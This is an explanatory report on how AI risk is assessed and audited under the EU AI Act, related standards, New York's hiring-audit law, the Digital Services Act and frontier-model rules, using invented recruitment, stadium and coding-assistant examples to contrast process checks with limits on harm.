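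Article 9 explicitly requires thresholds only for testing. A provider must test its system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The company might decide beforehand that the software may wrongly reject at most 10% of qualified applicants of either sex, and the software would then pass for both groups. But this threshold limits the error rate, not the number of people affected. If the customers received 2 million qualified applications a year instead of 20,000, the same software would pass the same test and wrongly reject 120,000 people instead of 1,200. Article 9 does not require the provider to derive the threshold from a limit on harm.

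Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information. An estimate of all the harm a system contributes to, such as the $96 million for the coding assistant in the earlier example, may therefore include losses that fall outside the article.

Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness (steady performance despite errors or unexpected inputs) and cybersecurity, but sets no figures. A result under Article 15 is a performance measure, so it can be an input to a risk estimate, but it is not an answer to any of the three questions about process, soundness and acceptability. A system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15.

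All this evidence goes into the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists what it must contain, including the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it will be used, its foreseeable unintended outcomes and a detailed description of the risk management system. That description again addresses the process question. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, which concerns the soundness of the measurements, not of any estimate of harm. The recruitment company would have to report the 4% and the 8%, but it would have to report the figure of 1,200 people only if its own risk process produced it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

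### A recruitment system under internal control

Under Annex VI, the recruitment company assesses itself in three steps. First, it checks that its quality management system (its documented procedures) meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to see whether the software complies. Finally, it checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring the software on the market match that documentation. If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity.

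The provider therefore asks and answers all three questions. Suppose it allows its software to wrongly reject up to 500 more qualified women than qualified men each year. If the actual difference is 400, the software passes. A competitor with the same software and a limit of 100 would have to improve it or keep it off the market, even though the two companies may both have followed the procedure correctly.

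Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body, point out that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system. The annex has no equivalent of the surveillance that a notified body carries out. The evidence may go unseen outside the provider unless an authority asks for it once the software is on sale. If the provider built the software on its own general-purpose model, that authority is usually the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The AI Office can order access to the system, inspect the provider's premises and appoint outside experts. Those powers could expose a bad estimate, but probably only after some applicants have missed out on a job because of it.

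The Act exempts a system listed in Annex III even from self-assessment if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts applications to a common format might qualify, but software that rejects applicants would not. The provider alone judges whether the risk is significant, and has to document its reasons before marketing the system and register it in an EU database.

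### A biometric system before a notified body

Another example is a company whose cameras pick out banned spectators at a football stadium, in a country where the law permits this. In the company's tests, the system raised a false alarm for one in 10,000 visitors who were not banned. At that rate, a stadium with 40,000 visitors per match would have four false alarms per match and 100 over a season of 25 matches.

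If this company needs a notified body, it chooses one and applies under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The body first examines the company's quality management system, asking the process question as any auditor of a management system would.

The examination of the technical documentation goes further, because the body can have full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this. Suppose it finds that the company took all its test images in daylight, although five of the 25 matches take place on winter evenings. The body may require further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the company's testing, it must carry out suitable tests itself. If the rate on those evenings turns out to be one in 2,000, the system stops 20 people at each of those matches instead of four, and the season's total rises from 100 to 180. The examination therefore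 checks soundness, and Annex VI has no equivalent check by an outside body.

The body's access to the trained model is more restricted. The body must give reasons for its request and must first exhaust all other reasonable means of verifying conformity. This restriction hardly matters for the false alarm rate, which outsiders can measure by running the system. It matters more if the body suspects a hidden fault that ordinary tests would miss.

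Much of the harm also depends on facts outside the system, such as how a stadium responds to a false alarm. A steward may ask the person a polite question, or staff may hold them in a locked room for an hour. The notified body's power to demand further evidence seems broad enough to cover these responses. But Annex VII describes in detail only the access to data and models, and a body that examined only those would learn a good deal about the 180 alarms without finding out much about what happened to the people flagged.

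The body then has to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 9's requirement that residual risk be acceptable. The Act does not specify how to decide this. The body might judge whether 180 wrongly stopped spectators are too many, or it might check only that the company had reasons for its own limit and kept to it. The first approach lets the body, a private firm, decide how much public risk is acceptable, while the second makes the outcome depend on a limit the company chose.

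A certificate can carry conditions, and the notified body must assess any later change that could affect the system's compliance. It also audits the provider periodically and may run additional tests during those audits. If the company replaced its face-matching model after the first season, the figure of 180 would no longer be good evidence, and the body would have to decide whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment.

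### What the draft standard on risk management adds

Standards are supposed to turn these general duties into something an assessor can check. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, is the draft standard for Article 9. The two European standards organisations sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026, so its text may still change. It applies methods from product safety, and some of its vocabulary comes from the risk management standard for medical devices.

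Under the draft, the provider's management first needs a policy for establishing risk acceptability criteria. The provider then sets criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Next, it identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, compares the estimates with the criteria, adds safeguards and evaluates the remaining risks. It evaluates the overall residual risk separately, because risks that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. The provider continues to collect information after the system is on the market.

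According to its scope, the draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The recruitment company's limit of 500 and its competitor's limit of 100 could both be objective, since anyone can check whether a number exceeds them. Much of the assessment of acceptability therefore becomes a check on whether the provider followed a proper process in setting its criteria and then applied them. This favours the second of the two approaches open to the notified body in the stadium case.

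A self-chosen limit is still useful if the provider sets it before seeing the estimate. If the recruitment company then found a difference of 400, it could not raise its limit from 300 to 500 without leaving a trace in its records. The draft also has an annex on the evidence behind the criteria and another on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, although people disagree about whether any level of such interference is acceptable. Both annexes are informative, which in a standard means they contain guidance rather than requirements.

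The draft keeps the Act's definition of risk, and its scope calls for objective criteria but not numerical ones. It also tells providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. A provider could therefore probably conform without a simulation like SaferAI's. But the draft also notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so a provider whose system might help criminals cannot leave them out of its estimate merely because they break the terms of use.

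### Which standards count so far

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for AI providers, is so far the only standard for high-risk systems that gives a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act and as part of a broader suite. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each standard and cites it in the Official Journal only after a positive assessment. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

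EN 18286 mainly helps with assessing a provider's processes. In the draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025, "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft includes a clause on actions to address risks and an informative annex on estimating the impact on affected persons. But a presumption that a provider has a proper quality management system does not extend to its risk estimates or to the risk it accepts.

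According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the other standards are still in development. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points to a code of practice instead.

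This delay determines which assessment route is open to biometric systems. The stadium company may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, to the Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 does not cover accuracy or risk management, so with only the standards cited by October 2026, the company would need a notified body. If the Commission cites the remaining standards before December 2027 and the company applies them in full, it could choose internal control. The evidence would then receive less outside scrutiny, even if the standards set no limit on risk.

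### AI inside regulated products

For a medical device, a lift or a toy, the Act uses the conformity assessment procedure in the law on that product. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures for every product law in Section A of Annex I as it stood before the Omnibus. They found that many differ fundamentally from Annex VII, often because they do not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. For medium-risk protective equipment, for example, a notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer itself then checks that the finished products match it.

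A single examination before sale is reasonable for a helmet, whose shell stays the same. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for AI systems that are opaque or keep learning in use. Such a system can become more biased because its outputs influence the data it learns from, and an assessor would miss this by examining it only before sale. The assessor therefore needs to return later to check whether the company is following its procedures.

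The argument for borrowing is that it avoids assessing the same product twice. The Commission had this aim as early as 2020, before it proposed the Act. A maker of AI-equipped medical devices can add the evidence on AI to its existing risk file and have one body assess the whole product. Two separate assessments would cost more, which hits small companies hardest, and could lead to conflicting demands. Jacobs and colleagues found that the competence accreditation bodies require of assessors under the product laws largely matches what the AI Act needs, which supports the argument in one respect. The argument also seems strong for most medical devices, because their main procedure already covers both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It is weaker for the protective equipment, where the borrowed procedure lets the manufacturer skip a check that nobody else carries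 out.

The Omnibus largely addresses the objection about audits. Under the amended Article 43, assessors of AI in these products must also assess the provider's quality management system, and Annex VII's surveillance rules apply. The Commission's original proposal would have added this assessment but removed the rules on examining the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass without anyone examining the AI system itself. The final text adds the assessment and keeps the documentation rules.

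Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards do without a notified body, and the Omnibus keeps this option if the standards also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. But the quality management rules that the Omnibus adds describe work for a notified body, and the amended article does not specify who does that work when no notified body is involved.

The Omnibus does not resolve the second objection, which is that the risk class leaves out the risk that AI adds to a product. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Legislators mostly wrote these product laws without AI in mind. A product that was harmless enough to need no third-party assessment keeps that status when the maker replaces a simple switch with a neural network, even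 if the network can fail in ways the switch could not. Jacobs and colleagues note that, according to one of the Act's own recitals, AI may bring risks that the product laws do not address.

The most serious example Jacobs and colleagues give is custom-made medical devices. Most of these need no third-party assessment, however dangerous they are. The exception is implants in the highest risk class. Software made to order for a diagnosis, where a mistake could kill the patient, can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, and its provider then has no duty under Article 9 to estimate the risk. The medical device rules still apply, but Jacobs and colleagues consider the gap a design failure, probably unintended, that needs urgent correction.

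The Omnibus narrows the high-risk class. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those cases it may limit the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 15. Whether this weakens the risk evidence depends on how strictly the Commission compares the two sets of rules.

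### Who may act as a notified body

A notified body needs a designation for the kind of AI it assesses. In the Omnibus, the European Union introduced a list of codes for these designations, covering product laws, types of biometric system and underlying technologies. The stadium system would need a body with the code for remote biometric identification and probably also the one for machine learning on images and video. No code covers skill in estimating harm. For assessments under Annex VII, the European network of accreditation bodies recommends accreditation as a product certifier, because the work includes reviewing technical documentation as well as a management system. This accreditation makes it more likely that a body can check a false alarm rate.

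Bodies already designated under a product law may assess AI in those products for the time being, if their existing designation shows that they meet some of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. If the product law provides for it, a body can apply for both designations in a single application. A body designated under several product laws has to apply under the AI Act only once.

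If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office is in most cases responsible for the assessment before sale. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. A public authority is therefore answerable for the choice of assessor, although the provider pays the costs.

Member states report each designation through an electronic tool that the Commission runs. The Omnibus does not state how many bodies have been designated under the AI Act, but its recitals cite the slow creation of national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the rules.

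## Internal audits, management-system certificates and audits required by law

The AI Act's assessment duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so today's AI audits happen for other reasons. Some companies have their own auditors examine their AI systems, and some pay for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because customers ask for one. Two laws already require audits. Employers in New York City need one for automated hiring tools, and the largest online platforms in the EU need one every year.

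### Internal audit

Many large companies divide risk management among three groups, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. The team that builds a product is responsible for the risks it creates. A risk or compliance department sets rules for that team and challenges its judgements. Internal audit checks the work of both and reports to the board, so the managers under review cannot easily suppress its findings.

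At the developer of the hypothetical coding assistant, the product team would produce the estimate of $96 million a year, and the risk department would question its inputs. An internal auditor would then check whether the department did this before release, whether the person who did it understood cybercrime, and whether the company had set its limit beforehand. The auditor would not normally produce the estimate, because they could not then review it independently.

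The idea of internal audit for AI goes back to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), a team mostly from Google, and their paper *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Their audit accompanies development and has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, which of the company's principles apply and whom the system might harm.
2. Mapping: they find out who built and tested which part, and interview those people.
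3. Artifact collection: they gather documents, such as descriptions of the training data, and note which ones are missing.
4. Testing: they try out the system themselves, including with hostile inputs, and rank the dangers by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and draw up a plan for reducing the risks before launch.

The ranking in the fourth stage is ordinal, so a company can complete all five stages without estimating how many people the system will harm or how much money they will lose.

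Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that internal auditors have better access than outsiders but more reason to be lenient. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the whole system and its surroundings. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal, and developers took part in 46.6% of them, so access seems to matter a great deal in practice. Developers know the system best, but if they also judge the results, the company loses the separation that internal audit is supposed to provide. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models should make somebody explicitly responsible for internal assurance.

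Even insiders have full access only to their own company's technology. One case in the review is an ethics audit of AI development at the drug maker AstraZeneca. Outside partners supplied some of the training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. A firm that builds its coding assistant on another company's model has the same problem. Its auditors can check how the firm used the supplier's figure for blocked requests, but they may be unable to verify the figure itself.

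### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a company's management system for AI met the standard's requirements when the certification body audited it. The requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, cover subjects such as leadership, planning, operation and improvement. They include internal audits, so the certification body relies partly on the company's own checks. The company also sets the criteria for accepting its AI risks and decides which of the standard's controls apply, giving reasons for leaving any out.

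Suppose two firms sell coding assistants. The first expects its product to add $5 million a year to losses from cybercrime and accepts up to $10 million. The second expects to add $56 million and accepts up to $100 million. Both can obtain the certificate if they follow a documented method, stay within their own limits and review the results on schedule. A customer who sees only the certificates cannot tell that the second product is expected to add about eleven times as much to losses as the first.

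Most of the evidence in such an audit may not concern the AI system. *CEDAR-42001* divides clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions and applies them to an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. The answers to 127 questions were about the company's governance, and the other 32 were about a particular layer of the robots' technology or its supervision, such as sensing, communication or decision-making.

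ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, notably on auditors' competence. An auditor who understands language models is more likely to notice that a risk assessment has left out an obvious kind of misuse, but even a very competent auditor has no duty to estimate the losses independently.

A certificate would be more informative about the size of a risk if somebody had measured how much good management reduces harm. Kim and colleagues, whose own method assesses both process and results, rely on the widely accepted premise that the way a company designs and governs a system affects how the system behaves. They do not try to establish this link, and note that a rigorous test would need long-term studies across several fields. The premise is plausible, but a buyer can't use it to work out whether certified companies cause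 5% or 50% less harm than others.

### Adding grades to a pass or fail

*CEDAR-42001*, published in June 2026, is designed to get more information from the same audit. The assessor still records the usual finding for each question, such as conformity or a minor or major nonconformity, and then scores the practice behind the answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: traceability, operationalization, monitoring, improvement and integration with other parts of the system. Software compares the resulting maturity level with a target and recommends an action. The target is higher for practices whose failure could do more damage.

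A practice can conform and still score badly. For instance, a company may have a well-documented procedure for testing its robots' vision software and follow it before every release, but never check how the software performs afterwards. The procedure might score 4 for traceability and operationalization and 1 for each of the other dimensions. *CEDAR-42001* bases its assurance grade on the average score for the last three dimensions, where 2.5 or more is "high" and anything below 1.5 is "low". The procedure would pass the audit with a grade of "low".

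The invented robot company had many such results. Its conventional safety engineering was good, with an independent emergency stop and tested stopping distances. But nobody monitored the AI models in service, and the management system excluded the network that carried stop commands to the robots. The company conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (89.9%), and 49 of those 143 answers (34.3%) earned a high grade. Under four other ways of setting the grades, that share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These figures depend on the evidence the researchers wrote for the company, so they don't show how common the gap is among real certificate holders.

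The researchers also applied the questions to the robotaxi operator Cruise, one of whose cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. They could answer only 51 of the 159 questions from public records, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. Records from an accident investigation focus on what went wrong, so this result mainly shows that the questions can be used to describe a known failure.

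The grades are still averages of ordinal scores, not estimates of harm. The software always gives the same output for the same scores, but the researchers have not tested whether two assessors would assign the same scores. *CEDAR-42001* presents the grades as a guide to what a company should investigate next, for example with penetration tests or a safety analysis. This more modest use seems justified, since a low grade for monitoring is a good reason to measure how the vision software performs in service.

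### The impact ratio in New York

New York City requires a number but sets no limit for it. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law under which employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The text and the later rules, both in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of them. For a tool that selects candidates, the formula is:

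impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. The ratio for men is 1.00 by definition. Before using the tool, the employer must publish on its website the ratios, the selection rates and the number of applicants in each group.

Four invented cases show that ratios do not measure how many people a tool affects. Each case has equal numbers of men and women. The last is the recruitment software from the discussion of the AI Act, assuming that only qualified people apply.

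| Applicants of each sex | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women | Difference in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 0.67 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 (30%) | 20,000 (20%) | 0.67 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 20 (2%) | 0.67 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9,600 (96%) | 9,200 (92%) | 0.96 | 400 |

The same ratio of 0.67 can correspond to a difference of 10 people or 10,000. The recruitment software has by far the best ratio, although it wrongly rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. An impact ratio is therefore a performance measure. To estimate harm from it, an analyst would need at least the number of applicants, which the employer has to publish, and some idea of how much losing an interview harms a candidate, which the law does not cover.

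Neither the law nor the rules set an acceptable ratio. The rules include a worked example of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, but they do not forbid an employer to keep using such a tool. The city took its calculation from federal guidelines on employee selection but did not adopt their four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

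An employer breaks the law by using a tool without a current audit, failing to publish the results or failing to notify candidates. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so 100 days of unaudited use could cost $149,000. The law sets no penalty for a ratio of 0.33, but candidates keep the right to sue and could try to use the published figure as evidence of discrimination.

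The ratios are unstable for small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if men have the twenty highest scores and the employer interviews only the top twenty, no woman gets an interview. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that the measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution, and reports a similar failure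 in data from a real recruitment application.

The arithmetic is simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to do this, but they list data reliability among the remaining problems. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Two auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool without either making a mistake.

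Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), from a team that has published audit reports under the law, adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the required calculation, on the grounds that mathematics alone cannot capture the effects of bias. These criteria cover some of the processes examined in a management-system audit, but the framework still doesn't set a limit.

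### Who complies, and who checks

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 appeared in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion can argue that it needs no audit because neither counts for more. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders rarely know how they weigh the scores.

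Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, or stopped using them. If bad results led employers to drop their tools, the law is working even though it sets no limit. But the published ratios make the tools in use look fairer than they are if employers kept using tools with bad results and did not publish those results. Readers cannot tell from the published audits which explanation is right.

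The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time acknowledged in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for enforcement when the law passed, and had not received many complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that helps to explain the lack of complaints. Auditors had called the city's 311 hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one case, the caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

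The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or the expertise of the city's technology office. Because the comparison covers only companies that had published audits, it cannot be used to estimate how many others should have done so.

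The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations beyond those reported, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because the department relied on complaints and most test calls were misrouted.

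The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more and better audits, but it would not give the department a ratio at which to ban a tool.

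### Opinions on a platform's risk assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring an audit of risk estimates. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most of these use AI to recommend content. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) mentions the Act's yearly independent audits, alongside New York's, as already required.

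Article 34 requires a platform to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, such as risks to elections, children's well-being or freedom of expression, and to consider how severe and probable they are. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. Under Article 37, an outside firm paid by the platform then examines whether the platform has met these and its other duties under the Act.

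Suppose a video platform finds that 5% of its teenage users see videos promoting extreme diets in a typical week. It changes its recommendation system, and the share falls to 2%. The auditor can examine how the platform drew its sample, whether it counted the right videos and whether it considered how harmful they are. New York's law leaves such checks on soundness to the auditor's discretion. But the auditor also has to decide whether the change was effective enough, and the Act contains no figure to compare with the 2%.

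Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. Limited assurance means the auditor has done some checks and found no sign of a serious error. Reasonable assurance is a positive conclusion based on more evidence, and is high but not absolute. The European Commission's rules for these audits, adopted in 2023, require reasonable assurance. The level of assurance describes how sure the auditor is that the platform has complied with the Act, not how likely the platform is to be safe.

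The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline for taking them. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or to justify not doing so. If the auditor cannot judge a point, for instance because the platform kept no record of what its system recommended before the change, Article 37 requires the auditor to explain why in the report. An auditor who cannot check a risk estimate such as the 5% therefore does not have to accept or reject it.

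### What auditors use numbers for

The review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026, gives a wider view of what AI audits produce. It covers 58 documents, selected from an initial pool of 4,259, on audits of how AI systems work together with other software, users and institutions. Healthcare was the most common application, followed by hiring. An audit could have more than one kind of output.

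| Output | Share of documents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative metrics | 53.4% | Confirming a suspected risk and how serious it is |
| Pass/fail or other categorical results | 34.5% | Same as for quantitative metrics |
| Audit summaries or reports | 19.0% | Making the procedure consistent and traceable |
| Lists of questions | 17.2% | Finding possible risks |
| Standards or certifications | 3.4% | Same as for summaries and reports |

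The percentages correspond to 31 documents with quantitative outputs and 20 with categorical ones. At least 11 documents therefore describe audits that produce numbers but no pass-or-fail result, as New York's audits do.

The quantitative outputs were performance measures and statistical tests, which auditors used to check whether a system met expectations set in advance. Davis and colleagues criticise an audit of AI tools for detecting melanoma because it was presented as an assessment of whole systems but measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity (the share of melanomas a model detects).

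Auditors found it harder to set thresholds for a whole system in real use than for its components, because people agree less on what counts as good performance at that level. They often asked specialists to interpret the results. This may be the best available solution in a hospital, where a radiologist can review the cases the AI got wrong. But the verdict then depends on which specialist is chosen, unless the auditor wrote down beforehand what would count as a failure.

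The review, whose search ended in November 2024, is better evidence of what researchers propose than of what auditors do. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and those that discussed certification mostly treated it as hypothetical.

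## Outside review of the most capable models

The AI Act does not require an outside body to approve the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Neither do the frontier-model laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. Developers instead write their own safety policies, let outside specialists test some of their models, and occasionally give a reviewer access to internal data.

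Product-style conformity assessment starts from what the product is for. The notified body in the stadium example could count false alarms because it knew the cameras were meant to pick out banned spectators. A frontier model has no such single purpose. It can draft a contract for one customer and search a network for weaknesses for another, and its error rate on the first task is a poor guide to its performance on the second. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems, and that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses. It adds that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its instructions and on the tools and software around it. An assessor who tests a model in a chat window may therefore learn little about the same model with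 internet access and permission to run code.

Product law also applies too late, because its duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. A developer can use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, and someone could steal the model during that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposes stating the conditions under which each finding remains valid, since a change to the model or its surrounding software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

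### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

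The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider develops scenarios and risk models that show how the AI system could lead to harm. SaferAI's stage-by-stage method is one way to do this. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

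The code lets providers choose the format of the estimate. A provider may describe a cyber risk as "moderate", or as "unlikely, with high impact", or give numerical ranges such as a 1–5% probability of €1–10 billion in damage. Multiplying the ends of those ranges gives an expected loss between €10 million and €500 million. Although this range is wide, an assessor could compare it with a limit and later check it against actual events. An assessor could do neither with "moderate" unless the provider had defined the word.

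The provider also writes its own acceptance criteria. It must define risk tiers by what the model can do, and justify them. One tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model tests below that tier, with a safety margin for errors in the tests, the provider can accept the risk and release the model. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional, so a provider can estimate probability and severity, as the code requires, and then decide from capability scores alone.

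Both the provider's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions. The provider can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the provider searched early and properly for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators' work is "testing" in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The code does not require them to certify the provider's risk estimate or approve the release.

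Inside the company, Measure 8.1 of the code divides the work among four roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the measure, lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They correspond closely to the three lines described earlier, with the board above them. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people in these roles adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters particularly for assurance because it lets an internal auditor rerun an important test instead of relying on the product team's figures.

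### Enforcement in the EU and the state laws in America

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or take it off the market, and the Commission can impose fines. By late November it had begun with the mildest of these steps. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent questions to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

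An open letter from three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further. As Uuk summarises it, the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about matters such as computing use and test results. This seems a fair description of the code. The AI Office receives a provider's safety documents, but unless it runs its own evaluation, nobody outside the company has to reproduce the results the provider based its decision on.

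California's law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. As enacted in September 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that there was very little. An earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety protocols and incident reports and does not require an outside audit.

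SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it doesn't specify how probable such an incident has to be before the risk counts as material, or how probable it can be before a release becomes unacceptable. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a 2% chance of losing $1 billion (an expected loss of $20 million) from a 0.002% chance (an expected loss of $20,000).

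### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public example of an outside reviewer working on a quantitative estimate inside a frontier developer. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The assessment concerned how much faster AI progress at Anthropic had become, and how much of the increase was due to AI doing part of the research.

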